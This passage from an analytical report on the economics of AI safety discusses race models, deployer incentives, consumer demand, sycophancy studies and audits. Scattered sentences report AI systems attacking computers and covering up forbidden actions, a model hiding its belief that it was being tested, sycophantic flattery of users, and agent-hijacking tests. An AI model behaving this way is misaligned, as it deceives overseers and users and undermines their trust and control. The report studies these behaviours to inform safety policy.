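Tsoy also sets aside catastrophic risks and studies smaller errors that become rarer as training data accumulate. A travel agency can collect thousands of examples of bad advice, but nobody can collect examples of a disaster that has never happened, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe out of slightly lower profits. The model assumes that AI changes deployers' costs only modestly, so no deployer can use it to drive out the others, and that more safety training never makes a product less useful. The last assumption fits correcting false answers better than it fits safeguards against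 misuse, which sometimes block harmless questions.

The main model has only one developer, so it also has no race. Tsoy sketches a version with several developers and concludes that competition would lower fees but leave spending on safety unchanged, as long as deployers find it costly to switch. Developers in that version still gain nothing by releasing an AI model first.

### When an accident frightens customers away from all AI

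In Tsoy's model, a deployer that has fewer accidents takes business from its rivals, and deployers spend more on safety than is best for the industry. But an accident could also hurt rivals, if customers conclude that no company's AI is safe. Each company would then benefit from the others' safety, and would spend less than is best for the industry.

When one developer's model harms a customer, other customers may well avoid every developer's models, because they can't tell which are safer. Safety is much harder to demonstrate than ability. If a model can't solve a programming problem, a competitor can show in minutes that its own model can, and the customer switches. But if a model blackmails a customer, a competitor can hardly prove that its own never would. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million conversations takes about three million test conversations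 with no failures.

Anthropic has told investors that a serious safety incident involving any company's frontier AI (the most capable kind) could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry". The warning appears in the document that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public, in which 93 of the 335 pages cover risks (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic also warned that such an incident could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation, so part of the danger to its profits comes from democratic pressure.

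A company selling shares has a legal duty to disclose risks, so the passage is weak evidence about how Anthropic sets its safety budget. The argument is also in tension with Anthropic's marketing. Ortutay notes that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety, which can win sales only if those customers believe that some developers are safer than others. The argument and that belief could each be right about different accidents. A customer may change supplier after an AI system gives out the wrong refund policy, but a board may ban every supplier's products after an AI system attacks a hospital.

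If companies share a reputation, they have a selfish reason to share safety methods. A developer loses little by helping a rival avoid an accident that would hurt them both, but it loses customers if it helps the rival build a more capable model. This fits the complaint that developers publish their safety research but keep secret the work that improves their best models. However, publishing also attracts staff and admiration, which could be another reason they do it. Shared reputation is also a weaker explanation for publishing work on training from human feedback, which makes a rival's product better as well as safer.

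Even with sharing, developers would spend less on safety than is best for the industry. Suppose a serious accident would cost the developer responsible $100 million in sales and its competitors another $300 million. The developer would spend up to $1 million to lower the chance of the accident by one percentage point, though the same reduction would be worth $4 million to the industry. Harm to people outside the industry would widen the gap.

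### Does outside money replace company money?

Charities and governments also pay for safety research, but some of their money may only replace what companies would have spent. Under Tsoy's formula, if a deployer wants 100 training examples and a charity gives it 30, the deployer buys only 70. The gift saves the deployer $3,000 but doesn't change the number of accidents. Only a gift of more than 100 examples would make the product safer.

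Some people who advise funders therefore recommend against funding work that an AI company would probably do within a few months anyway. They prefer research too ambitious or too distant to earn a company money, ways to verify an international treaty on AI, or political advocacy.

The argument is strong for work that copies what companies already buy, but weaker for research that finds better methods. Suppose a university group halves the cost of a useful training example. In the formula, with *β* at 1, halving *λ* raises the deployer's target by 41% and cuts its spending on training by 29%. The product becomes safer, but a funder who looked only at the deployer's budget would wrongly conclude that the research had displaced safety work.

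Companies take time to adjust their spending, so outside researchers may produce a fix sooner, and a fix that arrives six months early prevents six months of accidents. Outside researchers may also choose different problems. A company has reason to remove the failures that customers see, and could do so by training a model to hide its bad behaviour, whereas a researcher worried about loss of control would want to know whether the behaviour had stopped.

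A more contentious version of the argument is that paying to prevent small failures may reduce work on larger dangers, because visible failures act as warnings that lead companies, voters and governments to demand more safety work. This effect is plausible, but it is a poor reason to let preventable accidents happen. Accidents hurt people, nobody can be sure beforehand that a failure will stay small, and public alarm doesn't reliably produce good policy. The argument also fails once AI systems are capable enough for the first visible failure to be a catastrophe.

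### Interpretability turns to the near term

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model, and for years much of it was far from any product. Anthropic's team mainly tried to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how they work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained in December that the team has moved over the past year towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team has also begun to study how models think at other levels of detail.

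Lindsey gives several reasons. Anthropic's current safety work increasingly needs interpretability to understand bad behaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will shape later models. Developers now check models largely by reading their answers and written reasoning, and the team fears this will work less well as models do more thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Finally, researchers are making progress on translating a model's internal activity into text, whereas a complete account of its mechanisms has proved difficult.

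*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, which shows what near-term work can deliver. The researchers train one copy of a model to describe in words its activations, the lists of numbers that make up its internal state, and another copy to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. A more informative description allows a better reconstruction. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers published their training code and trained versions for popular open models, so competitors can use the method too.

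Lindsey's reasons concern safety and technical feasibility, so they are not evidence that commercial pressure caused the shift. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly, with practical tests of progress. The two competing companies could have changed course because they face the same market or because their researchers ran into the same technical obstacles.

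Whatever the cause, the new work is closer to what a profit-seeking company would pay for. A developer that can detect its model planning an attack on a customer's network protects its sales as well as the public. No company has a similar commercial reason to fund the older project of understanding a neural network completely, so outside funding for that project is less likely to replace company spending.

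## Does a race between developers crowd out safety?

In Tsoy's model, no developer gains by finishing first, but in a race, being first is worth so much that developers trade safety for speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each developer divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. A catastrophe would hurt every developer, whoever caused it.

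In the model, developers shift resources from safety to speed when the industry's resources are split among more of them. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. When the number of developers exceeds a critical value, they keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for them.

### Why developers would race at a loss

An example with invented figures, simpler than the published model, shows how this can happen. The winner gains $100 billion if its AGI is safe. If it isn't, every developer loses $100 billion. All developers have equal resources, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total spending on speed. The chance that the winner's AGI is catastrophic equals the fraction of its resources it spent on speed. Each developer picks the fraction that is best for itself, given what the others do. The results are as follows.

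| Developers | Share of resources spent on speed (also the chance of catastrophe) | Expected value to each developer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +$20 billion |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −$9 billion |
| 5 | 29% | −$14 billion |

Developers spend a larger share on speed when they have more rivals, because speed then improves their odds proportionally more. With two developers, one that spends 10% more on speed raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 52%, a relative gain of 5%. With five, the same increase raises the chance from 20% to almost 22%, a relative gain of 8%.

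With four developers, each expects to lose $9 billion, yet none wants to quit. A developer that quit would give up its chance at the prize and still face a 27% chance that one of the others caused a catastrophe, which amounts to an expected loss of $27 billion. Dziuda likewise argues in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a catastrophe affects a company whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

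All four developers would do better if they agreed to spend only 5% on speed, which would give each an expected gain of $19 billion. But if one secretly spent 20%, it would have a 57% chance of winning and an expected gain of $32 billion.

### More resources, fewer developers

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, giving every developer more resources always brings AGI closer. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe when the number of developers is below the critical number, but raises the risk when it is above. This is probably because the number of developers affects whether they want AGI to come soon. Below the critical number, a developer wants speed both to beat its rivals and to enjoy the benefits earlier. If everyone has more computing power, AGI will come soon anyway, so each developer gains less by hurrying and has more room for safety. Above the critical number, developers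 would prefer AGI to come later, which restrains them a little. When AGI is coming soon anyway, holding back delays it less, so they hold back less.

A limit on computing power could therefore make a crowded race safer but a race between two developers more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In the model, a public project that puts safety first also helps, because it offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private developers to be more careful.

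These policies are hard to apply without knowing the critical number, which depends on the size of the prize and on how much of a catastrophe's damage the developers would bear. In the invented example, the number is three, but it rises to six if a catastrophe costs each developer $25 billion instead of $100 billion. Merging developers also has drawbacks not included in the race model, such as higher prices for customers and more power for the companies that remain.

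### Racing without cutting the safety budget

A race can add danger even if no developer spends less on safety. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, every developer always devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research. A developer that wants to go faster takes computing power away from customers instead. The danger still grows because safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a faster developer has less of it when it reaches each level of capability.

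Gan calculates how much danger a month's delay must remove before a developer will accept it. He measures danger as hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe, added up over the whole period. For *N* racing developers, the required reduction is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *r* is the monthly rate at which developers discount future profit, *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan sets *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 7.5% and, for three developers, *π* at 0.5. The first term is then 0.75%, three times the discount rate, because each developer counts only a third of the hazard. The second is 7.5%, which a developer requires to make up for letting rivals get ahead. The two terms add up to 8.25%. Under a common rule that slows everyone equally, a reduction of 0.25% is enough, because the industry counts the whole hazard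 and no developer loses ground.

The period in the table below runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for three developers | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
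| Two racing developers | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing developers | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures don't estimate the real risk. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose *κ* so that three developers would race at the scenario's speed. The comparison between rows is more informative, though it depends on the same assumptions.

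In this model, better safety research also leads developers to race faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and developers didn't speed up, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they do speed up, it falls only to 66%. The research is still worthwhile, but the added speed cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

The two models differ on what one cautious developer can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if one developer convincingly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, their response depends on the size of the prize relative to the business each developer keeps regardless of who wins. With three developers, rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint only if the prize is more than three times as large as that business. Below that threshold, they speed up. Gan concludes that a voluntary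 limit on speed achieves little unless it binds everyone.

Gan also finds that if all developers immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable, nobody could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read what they publish.

### Competing on safety and competing on speed

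Tsoy found that competition can increase spending on safety, while in the race models it increases danger. These results are compatible because companies spend more than is best for their industry on whatever takes business from their rivals, which is safety training for Tsoy's deployers and speed for racing developers.

A developer can face both kinds of competition at once. It may hire people to correct false answers because customers notice them, while shortening its tests for dangerous abilities because those tests delay its next release.

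Evidence that competition has crowded out safety is mostly anecdotal. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites OpenAI's disbanding of its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superhuman AI, as a sign that competition is driving a race to the bottom. It adds that many developers probably see falling behind as a greater threat to their survival than liability for a rare disaster. But a company can break up a team for other reasons, and Olson's count of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI in 2026 suggests that its safety work continued in some form.

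### Responsible development as a collective action problem

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of how racing erodes safety. In the model, developers differ in capability and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. When one developer does so, it encourages the others to do the same. The risk depends on how close the leaders are and on their "enmity", meaning how much they would dislike losing to each other.

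In that model, developers that know one another's capabilities can be more dangerous than developers that don't, because they may discover that the race is close. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that this holds only when a lead in capability largely determines who wins. Otherwise, public knowledge of capabilities makes everyone better off.

Askell and colleagues describe responsible development as a collective action problem, in which companies would all gain by cooperating but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Suppose a developer's payoff is 10 if it and its rival are both careful and 4 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it gets 8 and the careful one gets 0. A developer then expects to do better by being careful only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. A fine of 2 for cutting corners would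 lower that threshold to one-third. If the payoff for cutting corners alone were 12 and there were no fine, a developer would do better by cutting corners even if it were certain that its rival would be careful.

Askell and colleagues generalize this calculation and identify five things that make cooperation easier: more trust, a larger gain when everyone is careful, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from cutting corners alone, and a worse result when everyone cuts corners. Customers, courts and regulators can change the last four. Askell and colleagues think this is why drug companies, which also profit from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety.

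They also doubt that being first is always an advantage. A later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and AI development may be a continuing effort to stay ahead rather than a race with a finishing line. They therefore present their argument as an analysis of pessimistic cases.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If they are right, an agreement to slow down will fail unless somebody enforces it. Critics reply that a reckless winner would also suffer from the catastrophe it caused.

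Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, set out when each side is right. They model two countries, but the reasoning also applies to companies. Whoever gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A country that stays careful while the other accelerates still has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than one-half. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore gains

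(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

If the gain from accelerating is more than *c*, the loss from the danger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, neither side wants to accelerate as long as the other stays careful. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, a side gains 12 by accelerating, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is 10 but not when it is 15.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes a similar calculation for a choice between building superhuman AI and not building it. If the other side holds back, building is a bad bet once the chance of catastrophe exceeds

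*W* / (*W* + *D*)

where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm of a catastrophe to the builder. If *D* is nine times *W*, the threshold is 10%. It is 50% if they are equal. Above the threshold the race becomes a stag hunt, a game in which each side cooperates if it is confident that the other will. One commenter objected that for an ageing decision-maker who expects superhuman AI to cure ageing, *W* could be enormous.

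Even in a stag hunt, each side races if it expects the other to. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes from a different model that competitors race however large the catastrophe would be. The winner and loser would both suffer the catastrophe, so its size doesn't change how much better winning is than losing. This reasoning holds if somebody will build the system anyway, but not if one company's restraint would lead the others to stop, because restraint would then prevent the catastrophe. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether developers can expect their rivals to stop.

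At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce one. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange, which fits a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating only if the other cooperates too. However, neither executive risked anything by making these statements. In the paper's model, two companies choose when to stop for good. If each immediately sees the other stop and both are known to be rational, neither goes beyond the point at which a company would stop if its rival stood still. Both may race until disaster if news of a stop travels slowly enough, or if each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop.

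Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that can pause and resume development. It was written after several AI chief executives backed a slowdown that September. In the model, companies race when the danger is low. When it is high, self-interest leads them to advance capabilities no faster than safety, and in between they may do either. Hiding new capabilities until release makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. So greater danger can discourage racing if developers believe the danger is real and can see what their competitors are doing.

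### Can a safer developer win?

Another objection is that safety can put a company ahead. A developer whose models businesses trust may earn more, buy more computing power and attract better researchers, so safety would not have to slow it down. Training from human feedback, for example, made models both safer and more useful.

In Gan's model, catastrophe is less likely when customers readily switch to a better product that arrives later, which a low *κ* represents. Halving *κ* cuts the chance of catastrophe with three developers from 75% to 49%. If being early made no difference to who won, the chance would fall to 12%. But customers have this effect only if they wait for safer models and can recognise them. They also have little influence over a developer that expects AGI to be worth far more than its present sales.

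### Safety research that only careful developers use

Some advocates of regulation worry that safety research could backfire. If research shows that models need more safeguards but no law requires them, careful developers will add them and slow down, while reckless developers won't. Investors may then prefer the reckless developers, whose more capable models also speed up their research. As a result, the leading company could end up less careful than it would have been without the safety research.

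Suppose a careful developer and a reckless one are equally likely to reach AGI first, with a 10% chance of catastrophe if the careful one wins and 30% if the reckless one does. The overall risk is 20%. Now suppose only the careful developer adopts a new safeguard, which halves the danger of its model but delays its work. If the delay cuts its chance of winning to 45%, the overall risk falls to about 19%. If its chance falls to 35%, the overall risk rises to about 21%. The safeguard raises the overall risk if it reduces the careful developer's chance of winning below 40%.

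The argument is strongest for safeguards that take a lot of time, such as long tests before release, and for decisions to refuse profitable contracts. It is weak for methods that also improve the product, because reckless developers will want those too. For example, other companies adopted parts of Anthropic's Constitutional AI although no law required it. In the example, if both developers adopt the safeguard and it slows them equally, the risk falls to 10%. The same research is therefore worth much more when a rule requires everyone to use it, or when using it adds so little delay or expense that no rule is needed.

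## Do customers reward safer AI?

A developer can more easily afford to be careful if customers prefer its models. Customers might prefer them because they work reliably, protect the customer's own interests, such as privacy, or are less likely to hurt anyone else. Customers reward reliability when they can see it, and many say they would pay for privacy. The evidence that they pay to protect other people is much weaker.

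### What privacy is worth to users

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Zou, who works at the company Profound, recruited them in June 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person made six choices between two invented subscription plans, and could refuse both. The plans differed in monthly price, whether humans reviewed the user's conversations, whether the company trained its model on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

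Researchers can turn such choices into prices because price and features vary independently. In Zou's model each plan has a score, and someone choosing between two plans with scores *A* and *B* picks the first with probability

exp(*A*) / (exp(*A*) + exp(*B*))

where exp is the exponential function. A higher price lowers a plan's score, and so does an unwelcome feature. Suppose each extra dollar lowers the score by 0.04 and human review lowers it by 0.448. Dividing 0.448 by 0.04 gives 11.2, so a plan with human review is exactly as attractive as one without it that costs $11.20 more. Those two effects are invented, but $11.20 is the value that Zou found.

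| What the user avoids | Average value per month | Non-sensitive tasks | Highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| Sponsored content in answers | $6.46 | little difference | little difference |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

An older experiment found people less willing to pay. In *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (2022), König, Wurster and Siewert gave more than 1,000 Germans similar choices between personal AI assistants. The participants valued an assistant that could explain its workings, but minor costs outweighed that benefit. They hardly cared how much energy it used. In a 2021 version of the paper, König and colleagues concluded that consumer demand was unlikely to produce explainable, energy-saving assistants and called for regulation. Japanese consumers,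 by contrast, valued transparency above performance, according to Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024). The Germans made their choices before ChatGPT existed, so their answers are a poor guide to what people would pay today.

### Why stated choices can mislead

Participants in Zou's experiment didn't spend any money. In the same survey, more than 80% of users were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Ignorance may explain part of the gap, since about 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Users who did know had adopted more privacy tools, such as temporary chats, even after Zou controlled for their level of concern.

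The plans in the experiment also differed in very few ways, which drew attention to privacy. A real customer has to notice it among many other things, including the model's quality. Zou also left out the choices in which people refused both plans, so the values apply only to people willing to take one of them. The ranking of the three features is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

Binding bids avoid some of these problems. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised models, participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random and offered it at cost to anyone who had bid at least that much. Participants did best by bidding what a subscription was worth to them. Someone who valued it at $6 but bid $3 would miss the chance to buy it if it cost $4, while a bid of $9 could mean paying $8.

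In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label that guaranteed their data would not leak. The average bid was close to the protection's monetary value, so people will pay for safety under some conditions. But the label removed all uncertainty about leaks, and participants could easily calculate what a leak would cost them. An AI developer can't offer a comparable guarantee that its model will never give dangerous medical advice.

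Developers also have limited room to raise prices. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT how they would respond to a 25% increase. Only 43.5% said they would keep their plan, while the others would downgrade, switch to a competitor or stop using AI tools. The increase offered them nothing new, and one that funded safety work they couldn't see would look much the same to them.

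Privacy concerns may affect sales less than trust does. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found no significant link between people's concern about privacy and whether they would pay anything for an AI agent, but people who trusted AI more were more likely to pay a monthly fee. Developers can earn that trust either by being careful or by advertising well.

### When users prefer the riskier answer

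Users can judge reliability best when mistakes are obvious, as in coding, where they can see that a program doesn't run. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of users but had a 33% share of coding tasks, though that share reflects Claude's ability as well as its reliability. For personal advice, users may prefer a worse answer.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter and agree with their users. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more inclined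 to use it again. Some of the harm fell on the other person in the conflict, who was less likely to get an apology.

OpenAI saw the same preference in its own tests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI compared possible updates to GPT-4o in April 2025. Users preferred one of them and returned to it more often. A team responsible for the chatbot's tone warned that this version was too eager to flatter, but OpenAI released it anyway. Its most vocal users hated it, and OpenAI withdrew it within days and sped up work on tests for sycophancy. Customer complaints therefore led to some safety work, but only after usage figures had helped cause the problem.

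In August OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was less flattering and better at recognising mental distress. Some users found it cold. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that emotional attachment played a part in at least 406 of 1,332 complaints about GPT-5 on a Reddit forum in the week after its release. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes an online campaign to keep GPT-4o, in which people wrote of grief and betrayal. People who post complaints are not typical customers, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

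More recent evidence suggests that users want only a limited amount of flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions on tasks such as investing and giving to charity, some of them with advice from a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot already gave 63% more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it. People found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again. The researchers also tested 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more flattery.

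The two experiments are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering model with one that didn't flatter, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering model with an even more flattering one. Users may like about as much flattery as today's models provide. If so, they would reject an absurdly flattering model, as they did in April 2025, but developers would have little commercial reason to remove the flattery that remains.

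Refusals are unpopular too. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), users were less satisfied with refusals than with made-up answers, although explaining a refusal helped. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that people reacted most negatively to flat refusals and least negatively to partial help. The type of response affected people's view of what was ethically appropriate far more than the user's intent did. A developer can therefore reduce the commercial cost of a safeguard by having its model explain refusals and help with the harmless part of a request.

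### Paying to protect other people

The largest consumer reaction of this kind came in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons and lost its contract. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later, and some social media users called for a boycott of ChatGPT. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States.

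*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports the immediate response, using estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that sells data on apps. Americans' removals of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day. But ChatGPT's daily American users fell only 2% over the week, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

It is hard to tell how much of the change lasted. In surveys of American adults by the research group Epoch AI, the share who had used Claude in the past week rose from 3.0% in early March to 4.4% in mid-March, and was 4.3% in early April. The first survey took place after the boycott had begun, so the share before the boycott is unknown, and respondents didn't give their reasons. ChatGPT's share of the app market had already fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year before the dispute, as Fortune (2026) reported. YipitData, which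 tracks shoppers' receipts, found that about 80% of people who paid for ChatGPT but not Claude in December 2025 were still active subscribers in June.

Customers in this episode reacted to a company's conduct, not to a change in how safe the models were. Still, some people evidently will change supplier over harm to strangers when the issue is simple and in the news, though others won't. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated sexualised images of real people without their consent in the weeks around New Year 2026. Fortune reported soon afterwards that Grok had reached its highest market share yet, 15.2%, up from 1.6% a year earlier. Most of that growth probably had other causes, but the scandal clearly didn't cause a mass departure of users.

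### What businesses buy

Businesses have more to lose than individuals, and they can write safety requirements into contracts. *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), commissioned by Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, surveyed 50 companies that sell AI security services, such as testing whether attackers can manipulate a model. The sellers thought clients mainly wanted protection from data breaches, disruption and attacks through suppliers, and they often mentioned regulatory requirements too. When clients showed little interest, it was usually because security wasn't a priority, they underestimated the risk of a breach, or they thought their existing measures were enough.

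These are the opinions of a small sample of sellers about their customers, and a security company will naturally think that people who don't buy have misjudged the danger. But the reasons for buying match what the externality argument predicts, since they concern the client's own losses and legal duties.

Businesses that worry about AI risks don't always check for them. In a 2026 survey by the insurer QBE, which profits from concern about such risks, 75% of British businesses feared AI risks in their supply chains but only 28% audited for them. *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026), by the trade association techUK, argues that most organisations buy their AI, and that the purchasing and legal staff who handle this are poorly placed to evaluate it.

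Models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek show that AI can spread quickly despite weak security. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that the models lagged behind American ones in security and performance. Downloads had risen by more than 1,000% since January, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Because those downloads came before the evaluation, many users may not have known about the flaws.

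### Why a clean record proves little

Even a diligent buyer can learn little about rare failures from a trial. Suppose one supplier's model fails dangerously once in 10,000 conversations and another's once in 50,000. If a buyer tries each model in 1,000 conversations, the worse model has a 90% chance of showing no failures and the better one a 98% chance. In about 89% of such trials, neither model fails, and the buyer will probably choose the cheaper or more capable one.

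If 100 buyers pooled their results, they would have 100,000 conversations with each model and could expect about ten failures from one and two from the other. That would usually be enough to tell the models apart. But if anyone could read the pooled results, they would be a public good, so each buyer would prefer to let others do the testing.

Some problems show up only across a very large number of users. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, though this doesn't show that ChatGPT caused them. At that rate, a firm with 100 employees using ChatGPT would have a 93% chance of having no such case.

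Random trials also miss failures that somebody causes on purpose. NIST describes testing an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an AI agent. The upgraded model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose sharply when the testers designed new attacks specifically for it.

### Audits and certificates

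Buyers can rely on specialists to judge a system for them. In an audit, an outside expert examines the system or the company's procedures. A purchasing officer with no technical training can then simply require a certificate in the contract. Independent tests spread the cost of looking for rare failures over many buyers.

This business, known as AI assurance, is growing. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British market that together contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. But the government admits that the quality of their services is unclear. At the time, UKAS, the national body that checks certifiers, had accredited none of the organisations that certify people's skills in AI assurance. Auditors also complain that companies won't give them the information they need, sometimes because it would reveal trade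 secrets.

The government considered three ways to raise quality:

- **Certifying or registering individual auditors** would show that they have the right skills, but nobody has yet settled what those skills are.
- **Certifying procedures**, such as a test for bias, would make audits more consistent. It could also fix a procedure in place before experts agree that it works.
- **Accrediting whole firms** would help buyers choose between them, but the firms offer such varied services that common requirements are hard to write.

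It decided to start with individuals because it thought the market was too young for the other two. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, a set of international rules for certifying the security of computer products, approval took six months to a year on average, and an AI developer may have replaced its model by then. Many firms opted out because of the cost.

A certificate based on the wrong tests could make buyers less careful. The upgraded Claude model would have scored well on the old hijacking tests while remaining vulnerable to new attacks. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor also has a reason to pick a lenient one. Audits are more useful to buyers if somebody else chooses the auditor, the tests change as attacks do, and the auditor states plainly what it didn't examine.

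Buyers must also want assurance. An earlier UK government study found that poor understanding of AI's risks, the rules and the value of assurance was limiting demand. A study published by Imperial College London found that defence and security buyers wanted independent testing, partly because they lacked the skills to check suppliers' claims themselves. They were held back by confusion about what assurance companies offered, lack of money and slow purchasing. Buyers who need an auditor because they lack technical skills may therefore also struggle to choose a good one.

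### Safety as a business

Some people who want more AI safety work think companies that sell safety tools should do more of it. Customers stop paying for a tool that doesn't help them, whereas a research group can persuade donors for years that its work is useful. Investors have far more money than the charities that fund safety research. Companies can adopt a product more easily than a research paper, and governments can more reasonably require a safeguard that is already on sale. Such tools can also work outside the model, for example by checking an AI agent's actions before they take effect.

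The main objection is that sales measure a tool's value to its buyer. A hospital will pay to stop a chatbot leaking patients' records, because the hospital would bear much of the cost of a leak. It has little reason to pay for research on keeping future models under human control. A firm founded to prevent catastrophes may therefore drift towards data security, with a good business reason for each step. It may also keep its best methods secret, or exaggerate how much protection its products provide.

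Critics often cite Anthropic, which was founded to make AI safer and now competes to build the most capable models. Its defenders reply that a small research group would have had no Pentagon contract to refuse. Both points are fair, but Anthropic is unusual. A company that sells monitoring tools has less reason to join that competition because it doesn't need to build a frontier model.

For-profit firms are well suited to supplying safety work that buyers already want or that rules require them to buy. In DSIT's survey, 70% of AI security sellers thought more client demand would encourage them to expand their services, and 51% thought legislation would. These sellers have an interest in laws that bring them customers, but such laws could also create a market for safeguards that protect people other than the buyer.

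## Does the threat of lawsuits make AI safer?

Few customers pay extra to protect strangers, but a court can make a company pay anyone it has harmed. Liability can therefore give a company a reason to prevent harm that its customers would never have noticed, though it works much better for some kinds of harm than for others.

### Lawsuits or rules?

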